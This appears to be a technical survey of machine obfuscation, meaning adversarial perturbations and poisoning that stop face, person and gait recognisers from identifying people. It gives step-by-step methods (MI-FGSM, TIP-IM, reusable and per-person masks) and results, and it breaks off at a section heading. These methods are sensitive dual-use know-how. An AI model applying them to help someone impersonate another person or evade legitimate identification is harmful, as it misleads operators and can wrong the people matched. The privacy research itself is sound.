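# Machine Obfuscation of Images: Hiding People from Face, Person and Gait Recognition by Evasion and Poisoning

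## How recognition systems identify people and where a user can interfere

Machine obfuscation means altering a photograph or video so that software fails to identify a person whom human viewers still recognise. The user, meaning the person seeking privacy, can do this in two ways. Evasion changes the image that somebody will later submit for identification. Poisoning changes the images that a recognition system learns from or compares against, so that the system later misidentifies unaltered pictures. The recogniser is the system that tries to identify people, and its operator is the company or agency that chooses, trains and runs it. Much of the literature comes from computer security and calls the user "the attacker", which can confuse readers interested in privacy.

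Evasion and poisoning both depend on a weakness of neural networks. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that an alteration too faint for people to see can change a network's output. For over a decade researchers studied such "adversarial examples" mainly as a security threat. Machine obfuscation uses them to protect people from recognition. Most of the work concerns faces, but the same approach extends to whole bodies and to gait, the way a person walks.

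Blurring, pixelating and face replacement have a different aim, because they hide the person from human viewers too. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services*, describe one such system, DeepBlur, which converts a face into the internal code of a face-generating network, blurs the code and generates a realistic new face from it. The result looks noticeably unlike the original. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, found the same of replacement methods generally: shape, skin tone and hair colour all shift, so the picture is of little use for sharing or for remembering the day. What the user gets in exchange is that much of the identity has left the image, although restoration software can sometimes rebuild an obscured face. Machine obfuscation leaves the identity in plain view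 and relies on the software missing it. (Chen and colleagues use "obfuscation" for blurring and replacement, and "adversarial perturbation" for most of what the word means here.)

### Face-search services in 2025 and 2026

Clearview AI, a New York company, is the usual example of an unwanted recogniser. Its crawlers collect face photographs from public web pages. Wenger and colleagues put the collection at over 3 billion images when the press exposed the company in 2020. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, gives more than 60 billion for May 2025, and the company now reports more than 70 billion images in its trade directory entry, Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. Since a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, its only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors, according to Hamilton (2026) in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a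 US appeals court opinion.

The law has not stopped the collecting. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and the two have since disputed whether UK law applies to the company. Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, ruled that it does, and that "behavioural monitoring" can include passive, automated collection of data for someone else's later use. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) adds that Clearview obtained permission that December to go to the Court of Appeal. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company still denies monitoring behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Vlačihová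 calculates that the European fines total 107 million euros and finds little enforcement of them. In the United States, Hamilton's court threw out a class settlement in July 2026 because of who had represented the nationwide class. The settlement would have given the people in the database a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in Clearview, but would not have placed any new limits on the scraping. The court did not decide whether the scraping was lawful.

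PimEyes sells a similar search to the public. Its *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* advertises a service "available for everyone" that covers billions of images and accepts up to five photographs at a time. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), found it online in Germany for 32.90 euros a month, with up to 75 searches a day. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping. Germany named its supervisory authority only in the summer of 2026, and the authority has not said whether the ban covers PimEyes or whether it is investigating the company.

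### One photograph, from web page to match

Suppose a friend posts a wedding picture that includes the user, and a crawler downloads it. A face detector marks a box around each face it finds, and any face it misses is not processed further. Software then rotates, scales and crops each detected face so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place in every image. This step, called alignment, changes the original pixels and anything a user has added to them.

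The feature extractor, a neural network, turns the aligned face into an embedding, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Nobody chooses what each number stands for. Training adjusts the network until photographs of one person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. Wenger and colleagues date the now-standard training method to 2015, when researchers added to the training objective a term that directly rewards separation between different faces.

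If the operator knows who is in the picture, or at least which web page it came from, the embedding and that label go into the gallery, the store of labelled faces against which the recogniser compares. If the operator wants to find out who is in the picture, the image is a probe, and the recogniser compares its embedding with the gallery. In the notation of Wenger and colleagues, with G for preprocessing, F for the feature extractor, D for the gallery and C for the matching step, the answer for a photograph x is

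C(F(G(x)), D),

and the user wants this to be anything but their own identity.

Comparison usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, cos(a, b), is 1 when a and b point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Some systems use straight-line distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length one, both measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). The recogniser reports a match when the similarity reaches a threshold set by the operator.

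Verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored one. Identification looks for the person in a probe image among everyone in the gallery, as a search service does. The false accept rate is the share of pairs of images of different people that the recogniser wrongly declares a match. A rate of one in a million would be strict for unlocking a phone, but applied to each comparison in a search of 70 billion images, it would return about 70,000 pictures of strangers. An operator at that scale has to raise the threshold, show the client only the top of a ranked list, or do both.

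Dodging means keeping the recogniser from matching the user to themselves, and impersonation means getting it to match them to a chosen other person. A stricter threshold makes dodging easier, because the altered embedding doesn't have to move as far, and makes impersonation harder. Dodging is enough for privacy, while impersonation gives the user more control over the outcome but may harm the person they are matched to.

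### An example with angles

Two dimensions are enough to show what dodging requires. In this example, every embedding is an arrow of length one, so only its angle matters, and the match threshold is a cosine of 0.30, or about 72.5 degrees. The user's clean probe lies at 0 degrees, and the gallery holds another photograph of the user, from a different day, at 30 degrees. The cosine between them is 0.87, so the recogniser finds the match. The user then alters the probe to move its embedding.

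| Angle of the altered probe | Cosine with its own clean version (0°) | Cosine with the other photograph (30°) | Does the gallery photograph match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.64 | Yes |
| −80° | 0.17 | −0.34 | No |
| 105° | −0.26 | 0.26 | No |

At 80 degrees the altered picture no longer matches the original, so a user who tested it only against the original would conclude that it worked. But the recogniser compares the probe with the other photograph, and their similarity of 0.64 is well above the threshold. A move of the same size in the opposite direction would have worked, as would a move past 102.5 degrees in the first direction. If the gallery also held a photograph at −30 degrees, a move of 80 degrees would fail in either direction. Real embeddings have many more directions to move in, but the user still has to get away from a whole cluster of their own pictures, most of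 which they may never have seen.

If the gallery also contains a stranger at 120 degrees, the probe at 80 degrees is more similar to the stranger (0.77) than to the user's own photograph (0.64). A recogniser that gives only its best match will return the stranger, and an experimenter would count the user as protected. But a search service that lists everything above the threshold will return the user's photograph in second place, where an investigator can see it.

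Poisoning works the same way, except that the user alters the gallery photograph before posting it, instead of altering the probe. Suppose the alteration moves the photograph from 30 to 110 degrees. A later, unaltered probe at 0 degrees has a cosine of −0.34 with it, so the search returns no match. But if a friend has posted another, unaltered photograph of the user at −20 degrees, the probe matches that one with a cosine of 0.94.

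### Five stages, and what a user can alter at each

Wenger and colleagues divide a recogniser's work into five stages, each of which meets the user's images at a different point.

| Stage | What the operator does | What the user can alter | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collection | Scrapes photographs or takes them | The supply: withhold pictures, cover the face, press platforms to block scrapers | Other people's cameras and uploads |
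| 2. Preprocessing | Detects and aligns faces | The image or clothing, so that the detector finds no face; or the face itself, by replacing it | Conspicuous clothing; a replaced face that no longer looks like the user |
| 3. Training the feature extractor | Trains a network on labelled faces, often millions | Photographs that end up in the training set | One person supplies a tiny share of the data |
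| 4. Building the gallery | Embeds and stores labelled photographs | Photographs before posting, so that the stored embedding is wrong | Clean photographs already in the gallery |
| 5. Matching | Embeds a probe and searches the gallery | The probe, by digital changes or by makeup, glasses or projected light | The user must do it every time |

Strictly defined, machine obfuscation covers stages 3 to 5 and the detection part of stage 2. Wenger and colleagues compared the stages in 2021 and judged that no existing tool at any of them gave lasting protection against recognisers that keep changing. Only stage 5 was unaffected by clean photographs already online, because a user who alters a probe already assumes that the gallery is accurate.

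Stages 4 and 5 can also overlap, because some operators add probes to the gallery after identifying them. US Customs and Border Protection does this with images of foreign travellers taken at entry points, according to Wenger and colleagues. A picture that the user altered to evade a single identification could then also corrupt a stored entry. Wenger and colleagues found no tool designed with this in mind.

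### Two different things called poisoning

The word "poisoning" covers interference at stage 3 and at stage 4, and the two have little in common in practice.

Training a feature extractor teaches a network to tell faces apart in general. The training set may contain millions of labelled images, and many operators, including large companies and government agencies, license a finished extractor instead of training their own. To damage this stage, protesters against face recognition would have to alter a large part of somebody's training data. Wenger and colleagues describe one method that adds "adversarial shortcuts", patterns that a network learns in place of real facial features. It works when the people using it can alter the entire dataset. Another method adds noise that makes the network treat an image as already learned, and it lowered accuracy on particular people by 16%. An operator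 who notices either method can discard the data and use another set.

To enrol a person in a gallery, an already trained extractor converts their photographs into embeddings, and the operator stores these with a name or a link. A single user can interfere at this stage because the photographs are their own. The extractor does not need to have been trained on photographs of that person. Chen and colleagues call this open-set recognition and note that most real uses are of this kind. Keeping one's face out of every training set would therefore not prevent identification, because one labelled photograph in a gallery would be enough.

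Part of the confusion comes from an intermediate case. Fawkes, a well-known tool from 2020, assumes that the operator trains a small classifier on top of a fixed extractor, using photographs of the people it is meant to recognise. The classifier learns from the user's altered pictures, so "training data" is a fair description of them, but the extractor does not change. Wenger and colleagues therefore place Fawkes at stage 4. Fawkes adds a faint alteration, called a cloak, to a photograph before the user posts it, and the term now also covers similar alterations by other tools.

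### What the user knows, controls and faces

A protection claim means little without its threat model, the list of assumptions about what each side knows and can do. Zhang and colleagues give a compact general form. The user applies a transformation T to an image x and releases T(x), subject to two conditions:

d(x, T(x)) ≤ ε and F(g(T(x))) ≠ y.

In the first, d measures how different the two images are, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most change the user will accept. The measure may count pixel changes or be designed to approximate what people notice. In the second, F is the whole unwanted system, not just the extractor, y is the answer its operator wants, and g is any processing the picture goes through on the way, such as compression, resizing or purification (processing meant to remove the perturbation). A method that withstands compression may fail against purification, so it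 matters which g it was tested with.

A user's knowledge of the recogniser ranges from white-box, where they have all its parameters, to black-box, where they have none. Zhang and colleagues add a grey-box level, where the target shares some component, such as a publicly available network, with something the user can inspect. Computing a perturbation normally requires access to a network's internals, so a black-box user computes it on surrogate models that stand in for the unknown recogniser. They then depend on transfer, which means that the perturbation also works against a system it was not computed for. White-box access is the informative worst case for attack research, but black-box access is the demanding test for a privacy tool, since hardly anyone outside Clearview can inspect its network. Of 30 tools that Wenger and colleagues counted in 2021, seven assumed white-box access and only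 12 had been tested on even one real-world recogniser.

Control over images is often the weakest point. Some tools assume that the user has no pictures online and can alter every one from the start. Most people have years of old photographs in circulation, along with whatever their friends, employers and local newspapers have posted. The assumption is easy to miss when results are reported as a protection rate, the share of test images for which the recogniser does not correctly identify the user. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues chose 50 people to hide, altered the 80% of images used for training and tested on the remaining 20%, which were left clean. This is a reasonable way to compare poisoning methods, but its results are less informative about a user whose clean graduation photograph is already in the gallery.

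Most tools also assume that the operator wants to recognise millions of people reasonably well and has no particular interest in the user. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted effort, such as hiring a private investigator, would probably defeat these tools. The assumption is also less reliable for public face search. PimEyes indexes faces indiscriminately, as the tools assume, but a customer may be looking for one former partner and have several unaltered photographs and dozens of searches a day. Evasion doesn't help against that customer, who supplies the probe (the image used for the search), and poisoning would have to work against every probe the customer tries. Evasion is better suited to cases where the user posts the picture that someone else will later search with, such as a portrait on an anonymous dating profile.

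The user of a cloak also has to act before the operator does. Zhang and colleagues note that the user cannot recompute the perturbation once the picture is released, whereas the operator can keep the file and run a different recogniser on it years later.

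## How an evasion perturbation is computed

A user who alters a photograph before posting it gets one attempt, so they must work out the alteration in advance. The calculation is easiest to follow when the user has a copy of the recogniser's feature extractor on their own computer. Methods for an unknown recogniser extend this calculation.

Let x be the clean photograph, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, δ the perturbation and f the feature extractor. The user searches for a δ that moves the embedding f(x + δ) far enough to change the recogniser's answer, while every entry of δ stays within the perturbation budget ε:

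|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

A common budget is ε = 16/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value rise or fall by up to 16 levels. Success depends heavily on the budget. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) tested a standard method on portrait photographs, using recognisers that received the whole photograph without aligning the face. The share of altered pictures that no longer matched their clean originals was 3% with a budget of 8 levels, 60% with 16 and 96% with 32.

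The user also needs a loss, a number that falls as the perturbation improves. For dodging, the loss is the similarity between the altered picture and the clean one:

L_dodge(δ) = cos(f(x + δ), f(x)).

For impersonation, let t be a photograph of the chosen other person. The loss is the similarity to that person, with a minus sign:

L_imp(δ) = −cos(f(x + δ), f(t)).

*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines both the impersonation loss and the dodging loss as squared distances between embeddings of length one. For such embeddings, squared distance and cosine similarity rank perturbations identically.

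The dodging loss measures similarity to one clean picture, although the recogniser will compare the probe with other photographs of the user. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks*, accept the clean picture as a substitute for those photographs because photographs of one person have similar embeddings. The substitution is only an approximation, as the earlier example of the probe at 80 degrees showed. A user with several photographs of themselves can instead minimise the average similarity to all of them.

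### Why a small budget is enough

Imagine a recogniser that computes a single score by multiplying each colour value by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A face crop of 112 × 112 pixels in three colours has 37,632 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one value by 16/255, or about 0.063, shifts the score by only 0.00006. But if the user lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one, all the shifts point the same way, and the score falls by

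37,632 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 2.36.

With random signs, most of the shifts cancel. The total is then typically about

√37,632 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 0.012,

which is nearly 200 times smaller. This is how a recogniser can cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on one with equally strong noise in a calculated pattern.

For any linear score with weights wᵢ, the largest drop within the budget is ε Σ|wᵢ|, which the user achieves by setting δᵢ = −ε sign(wᵢ). A feature extractor is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given picture. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, then takes the place of the weights. It has one entry per colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

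### From one step to fifty

The simplest method applies the linear rule once. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2015 as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇L(x)).

A single step uses the whole budget based on a gradient computed at the clean picture, and the approximation gets worse farther from that picture. Later methods therefore take many small steps of size α and compute a new gradient at each one. After every step, they project the result back into the permitted range by clipping any colour value that has moved more than ε from its original. Yang and colleagues, for example, used 50 steps of 1.5 levels each with a budget of 12 levels. A colour value can reach its limit in eight steps, which leaves most of the steps for corrections.

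In 2018 Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM (the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), is still the usual baseline. It starts with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0 and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient ∇L(xₜ) at the current picture.
2. Divide it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries and add it to the running total: gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁.
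3. Move every colour value by α against the sign of the total: x′ = xₜ − α sign(gₜ₊₁).
4. Clip x′ to within ε of the original photograph and to between 0 and 1. The result is xₜ₊₁.

The division in step 2 keeps one unusually steep gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step: μ = 0 gives the plain repeated method, and μ = 1 keeps everything. Suppose the scaled gradient entry for one colour value is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. Without momentum, the value moves down, up, down and up, and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the value moves down all four times. Momentum favours directions that persist along the whole path, and these are more likely to work on another recogniser.

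Dodging can stall at the first step because the altered picture is still identical to the clean one. Their similarity is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero. Rounding errors usually leave a tiny non-zero gradient, which is enough to start the method moving because it uses only the gradient's signs. Parlayıcı and colleagues found an exactly zero gradient for 1.3% of the images in one of their test sets, and counted those people as unprotected. Starting from a slightly randomised picture avoids the problem.

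### Making the perturbation work on an unknown recogniser

A user who wants to evade a commercial search service cannot compute its gradients, so they compute the perturbation on surrogate models and depend on it transferring to the service. Zhang and colleagues note that trained networks rely on faint image statistics that people don't perceive. If two networks rely on the same statistics, a perturbation computed for the first also affects the second. But each network also has its own peculiarities, and fifty steps of optimisation against a single surrogate will exploit those too. Most work on transfer tries to keep the perturbation from depending on these peculiarities.

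The most direct remedy is an ensemble, which means using several surrogates at once and minimising their average loss:

L(δ) = (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ(δ), for surrogates k = 1, …, K.

A direction that helps against only one of the K networks then contributes little. The choice of networks matters a good deal. In one experiment by Parlayıcı and colleagues, adding a single recent recogniser to four older surrogates raised MI-FGSM's success against an unseen 100-layer network from 46% to 81% of 300 photographs, but only from 6% to 23% when the network aligned the faces first. A single surrogate can also provide some variety. DFANet, which Zhou and colleagues describe, randomly switches off parts of the network's internal signals, so that each step uses a slightly different network.

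Input diversity varies the picture instead of the network. Before each gradient computation, the program randomly resizes the current picture and pads it back to full size, so the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. With momentum, the method is called DI-FGSM.

TI-FGSM (translation-invariant FGSM) smooths the gradient to help the perturbation work on slightly shifted copies of a picture. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, but blurring one gradient with a small filter gives nearly the same result. The perturbation then consists mostly of broad patches instead of pixel-sized noise. By Parlayıcı and colleagues' measure, slowly varying patterns carry 91% of its energy, compared with 36% for MI-FGSM.

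They compared the three methods at a budget of 16 levels and 50 steps. Dodging succeeded for 60% of photographs with MI-FGSM, 65% with TI-FGSM and 75% with DI-FGSM. When the recognisers aligned the faces, the rates fell but the order stayed the same. Yang and colleagues had found smoothing worse than both alternatives in their impersonation tests, so its benefit seems to depend on the task and the set-up. Input diversity helped in both studies, but only slightly in the earlier one, which used a single surrogate.

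Random resizing is a special case of a more general idea, averaging the loss over random transformations. The user lists the processing that the picture may go through, describes it as a random transformation T, and minimises the expected loss

E_T[L(f(T(x + δ)))].

In practice, each step draws one or a few transformations at random and uses their gradient. The range of T might include compression, brightness changes, small rotations and, most importantly, alignment, which resamples the face on a new pixel grid. The user cannot foresee every transformation, and an operator who knows about the perturbation can choose processing that removes it. Oh and colleagues modelled this contest as a game in 2017.

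Parlayıcı and colleagues include alignment in the average. At each step, their program passes the picture to the surrogates either whole or as an aligned crop, with equal probability. For the crop, it finds the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, shifts these points by a random amount, typically 1.5 pixels, and warps the face to the standard position. The shift allows for differences between face detectors. On these photographs, the results of two common detectors differed by 3.2 pixels. The warp has a gradient, so the program can trace its effect back to the full-size photograph without needing a gradient for the detector. LowKey, a tool from 2021, already computed gradients through alignment in this way, but most later methods dropped this step.

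Averaging over many conditions makes a perturbation weaker in each one. In the same study, perturbations computed for aligned crops alone beat the mixed version by 12 and 15 percentage points on two unseen recognisers that aligned faces, but trailed it by 35 and 19 points on whole photographs. A user who is confident that the operator aligns faces, as nearly all do, would do better to give aligned crops most of the weight in the average.

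### Leave-one-out testing

To measure transfer, researchers test the perturbation on a recogniser that was not used to compute it. Much of the face literature uses the same four recognisers. FaceNet is a Google design from 2015, and MobileFace is a compact network for phones, with about 1.2 million adjustable parameters. IR152 and IRSE50 are larger networks, with 152 and 50 layers respectively. In leave-one-out testing, researchers compute the perturbation on three of the four and test it on the remaining one, repeating the process until each has been tested once. The main reported figure is usually the average of the four results.

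In a dodging test, a photograph counts as protected if its similarity to the clean version falls below the held-out recogniser's threshold. For impersonation, its similarity to the target must exceed the threshold. The experimenter sets each recogniser's threshold to give a false accept rate of about 1%.

The method prevents the most obvious form of cheating, testing on the network that produced the perturbation, but it produces four altered versions of every photograph, one for each held-out recogniser, whereas a real user posts only one. The versions of the four networks that researchers use also date from 2016 to 2019, and a developer who tunes a method to raise the average has seen results on all four, even though each calculation leaves one out. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore added three newer recognisers that no method had used as a surrogate, along with two commercial services.

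### TIP-IM: ten possible targets and an aligned face

Yang and colleagues adapted these general techniques to faces in TIP-IM, the targeted identity-protection iterative method. They considered a user who posts a portrait, knows nothing about the recogniser or its gallery, and would rather not have the software mistake them for some random stranger. The method therefore uses a set of acceptable targets, either authorised identities or computer-generated faces, which the social media service can provide. The loss is

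‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖² − ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²,

which combines impersonation and dodging. For embeddings of length one, it equals twice the similarity to the user minus twice the similarity to the target.

Some targets are easier to reach than others, and the easiest may change along the way. At each step, TIP-IM tries a move towards each of ten targets, measures how far each trial picture has moved from the user and how close it has come to a target, and keeps the best one. This takes about ten times as much computation per step. Choosing one target at a time worked much better than moving towards the average of all ten. With ArcFace as the surrogate and MobileFace as the test recogniser, 70% of photographs matched a target using TIP-IM, compared with 37% using the averaging version.

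TIP-IM's optimisation changes only the aligned face, a crop of 112 × 112 pixels. The inverse warp then puts the altered face back into the photograph. The method therefore accounts for the processing that a real recogniser applies.

For the test, Yang and colleagues chose 500 people to protect and used one photograph of each as a probe. The gallery held about 10,000 images: the remaining photographs of these people, other photographs of the ten targets, and photographs of 500 more people. The table gives results with ArcFace as the only surrogate and a budget of 12 levels. In the first two columns of figures, an attack succeeds if the top result is a target. In the last two, it succeeds if the protected person is not the top result or not among the top five.

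| Test recogniser | MI-FGSM: target ranked first | TIP-IM: target ranked first | TIP-IM: user not ranked first | TIP-IM: user not in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (the surrogate itself) | 94.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| MobileFace | 14.3% | 69.8% | 79.4% | 68.8% |
| ResNet50 | 8.2% | 56.0% | 70.4% | 56.8% |
| FaceNet | 3.1% | 32.8% | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| SphereFace | 3.1% | 13.2% | 85.2% | 76.6% |
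| CosFace | 1.7% | 11.4% | 84.0% | 73.8% |

MI-FGSM was nearly as good as TIP-IM on the surrogate but almost useless for impersonation on other recognisers, so success on the surrogate predicts little about transfer. Dodging transferred far better than impersonation, as expected, because an embedding can move away from the user's in many directions but towards a given target's in only one. Even so, the user appeared among the first five results for 23% to 43% of photographs on the five unseen recognisers.

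The same paper tested a commercial face search from the Chinese company Tencent, which identified all 20 clean probes. After the probes were altered, a target ranked first for six of them and in the top five for 16. These counts don't show how often the user's own pictures remained in the list. When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran TIP-IM in 2026 with other surrogates and targets, recognisers that align faces failed to recognise the person in 43% of photographs.

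Perturbations of 12 or 16 levels can leave visible artefacts, so TIP-IM also adds a naturalness term to the loss, weighted by γ. This term, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average features of a batch of altered pictures with those of a batch of real ones. With ArcFace as the surrogate, raising γ from 0 to 3 increased structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, from 0.65 to 0.78. Higher values of γ also made the protection fail more often.

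Chen and colleagues object that the term constrains only the overall statistics, so individual pixels can still change unnaturally when the perturbation is strong. Yang and colleagues' own figures give this objection some support, since the discrepancy fell only from 0.757 to 0.752 while the visible quality improved considerably. The term is also awkward for someone with only one photograph, who has to build a batch from transformed copies or unrelated pictures. The published code sets γ to 0 by default, which switches the term off.

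### Matching someone else without ceasing to match oneself

A picture that passes for another person can still match the person it shows, unless the system returns only its best match. Most recognisers apply a threshold to each comparison separately, and an embedding can be close enough to two people at once. Zhou and colleagues call such pictures multi-identity samples and found some even among unaltered photographs.

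In an example with the earlier threshold of 0.30, or 72.5 degrees, the user is at 0 degrees and the target at 90. This separation is realistic because the average similarity between different people is close to zero on the four standard recognisers. The altered picture starts to match the target once it has moved past 17.5 degrees but keeps matching the user until 72.5 degrees, so it matches both in between. At 50 degrees, its similarity is 0.77 to the target and 0.64 to the user, which would count as a success in Yang and colleagues' ranking test.

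With full access to the recogniser, the optimisation can continue until the picture's embedding has entered the target's region and left the user's. An unknown recogniser has different boundaries, and a perturbation usually moves the embedding less far on it than on the surrogate. The embedding may end up just inside the target's region but still well inside the user's. Zhou and colleagues found that most perturbations that succeeded at impersonation in the black-box setting failed at dodging.

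One way to achieve both impersonation and dodging is to minimise their losses together, as λL_imp + L_dodge, where λ sets the balance. TIP-IM does this with λ = 1, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) combines the same two aims in an image-generating network. Zhou and colleagues found that the losses conflict, so improving one worsens the other. Fine-tuning a finished perturbation for dodging didn't solve the problem, because the new changes overwrote those that produced the impersonation.

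Their own method, Adv-Pruning, gives the two aims different parts of the picture:

- The first stage, priming, computes an ordinary perturbation with the combined loss.
- Pruning then ranks its entries by size and resets a chosen share of the smallest to zero. Small entries can change the network's output least, so removing them does little harm to the impersonation.
- Restoration fills the vacated places with new changes computed mainly for dodging.

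Zhou and colleagues considered a criminal who wants to pass as a victim and avoid being traced. For privacy, their result matters mainly when reading papers on face protection, which often give impersonation success as their headline figure. That figure does not measure whether the recogniser still identifies the user. Someone who only wants to stay unidentified can avoid the conflict between impersonation and dodging by minimising the dodging loss alone.

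### Where on the picture to spend the budget

The methods so far give every colour value the same limit. The linear example suggests that this is wasteful when some values matter more than others. Suppose half of the 37,632 weights have size 0.0015 and the other half 0.0005, so the average is still 0.001. An equal limit of 16 levels still shifts the score by 2.36. Limits of 25.5 levels on the values with larger weights and 6.5 on the rest have the same average, but they shift the score by 3.06. The difference can be larger in a photograph, because an aligning recogniser crops out part of the background and changes there have no effect.

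SSM-Attack, which Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın released in October 2026, learns how to divide the perturbation budget among the pixels of a photograph. They describe using a state-space network, which processes the image as a sequence and keeps a running summary, to predict a separate limit bᵢ for each pixel. No limit may exceed 0.10, or 25.5 levels. An iterative attack then searches for a perturbation with |δᵢ| ≤ bᵢ, clipping as before but to each pixel's own limit.

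The learned limits concentrate the perturbation on the face. The area that alignment keeps makes up 61% of the image area in the test photographs but contains 97% of SSM-Attack's perturbation energy. For MI-FGSM, the figure is 62%, about what an even spread would give. SSM-Attack's altered pictures also look closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.64 for MI-FGSM at 16 levels.

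It is less clear how much the learning itself contributes. In a separate experiment, the same researchers replaced the uniform limit with a fixed bell-shaped map centred on the face, keeping the average at 16 levels. Dodging success on whole photographs rose from 60% to 93%, matching SSM-Attack's result in their main test. The comparison is not equal, because the fixed map allowed up to 32 levels at its peak, more than SSM-Attack's cap. But it suggests that most of the gain comes from moving the budget onto the face, which a user can do without training a network.

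## Reusable masks, makeup and generated portraits

Iterative methods such as TIP-IM repeat their whole calculation for every photograph. A mask here means a perturbation that the user computes once and adds to every later photograph. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports 105 seconds per face for TIP-IM and Fawkes on a graphics processor, or 29 hours for a thousand photographs with one face each. Adding a precomputed mask took 0.0076 seconds.

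A mask saves time but still leaves noise on the face. Other researchers build the perturbation into a change that viewers might accept as deliberate, such as lipstick or retouching. This usually takes more computation per picture than adding a mask.

### How an operator can remove a shared mask

Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, listed what a perturbation would need before ordinary people could use it. It must work without access to the recogniser, leave the picture recognisable, run on a home computer and need no cooperation from the website hosting the photographs. Owners should also be able to reverse it without storing much data. Existing methods that worked on one photograph at a time needed too much computation and storage.

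Their first design was a single mask for everybody. They trained three small networks on photographs of ten celebrities and searched for one pattern that fooled all three on most of 200 pictures. This took 13 hours on a desktop computer, and the mask also worked on other people's faces. Clarifai, a commercial recogniser, identified 87% of the unaltered celebrity faces, 37% with the mask at double strength and under 6% at triple strength, where the pattern is easy to see.

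Reuse also gives the operator a way to remove the mask. Suppose several photographs xᵢ all carry the same mask δ. Adding the same amount to every value moves the median by that amount, so the pixel-by-pixel median of the masked pictures is m + δ, where m is the median of the clean ones. The operator inverts this median picture, like a photographic negative, and blends it in equal parts with a masked photograph:

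½(xᵢ + δ) + ½(1 − m − δ) = ½(1 + xᵢ − m).

The mask cancels out, leaving the photograph minus a generic face, at half the contrast. A recogniser can often still identify the person from this. Using as few as ten masked pictures, Rajabi and colleagues raised Clarifai's recognition rate from under 6% to 70%.

Their second design, k-RTIO, gives every picture a different overlay, so an operator has no common mask to estimate. The software takes three or four stock images, cuts them into blocks, shuffles the blocks with a secret key and mixes the result into the photograph. The owner can undo the mixing with only the key and the stock images. But at the settings where Clarifai recognised fewer than 7% of faces, the overlay made up more than half of the mixture.

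The median attack should work less well on a mask made for one person. Every photograph with the mask shows the same face, so m is that person's average face, and subtracting it removes much of the information used for recognition. An operator might still separate the mask from the face, because averaging photographs taken in many poses blurs the face but leaves a fixed mask sharp.

### Masks made for one person

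Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM* (short for "one person one mask"), compute a mask from up to ten photographs of the user. Let fᵢ be the embeddings of these photographs without the mask. The method considers every weighted average of them,

H = {Σ αᵢ fᵢ : αᵢ ≥ 0, Σ αᵢ = 1},

and searches for a mask that moves each masked picture as far as possible from the nearest point of H. A picture therefore gains nothing by moving towards another photograph of the same person. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the method protected four to seven percentage points more photographs than one that only moved each picture away from its own clean version.

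Zhong and Deng tested OPOM by masking only the probes. On their Privacy-Commons test set, they compared each probe with one clean photograph of the same person and about 10,000 pictures of other people. Masks that changed pixel values by at most 8 levels kept the correct person from being the top match for 63% to 87% of probes, and out of the top five for 52% to 80%, depending on which of six unseen recognisers was used. Chen and colleagues note that OPOM may fail when a new photograph differs strongly from the training pictures in pose, lighting or what covers the face.

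Chow and colleagues instead masked the gallery and left the probes clean. Their system, Chameleon, also limits the loss of structural similarity and picks surrogates that tend to make different mistakes. For ten celebrities with 123 probes, it achieved average protection rates of 91% to 97% against six unseen recognisers. These rates are for galleries in which every photograph of the user is masked.

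A user can also give the Chameleon mask to a trusted service, which adds it back to restore the face. For one actress, this raised recognition from 7% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversary can target anything a trusted party can reverse, so the user has to protect the mask like a password.

### Protego: masked photographs that match each other

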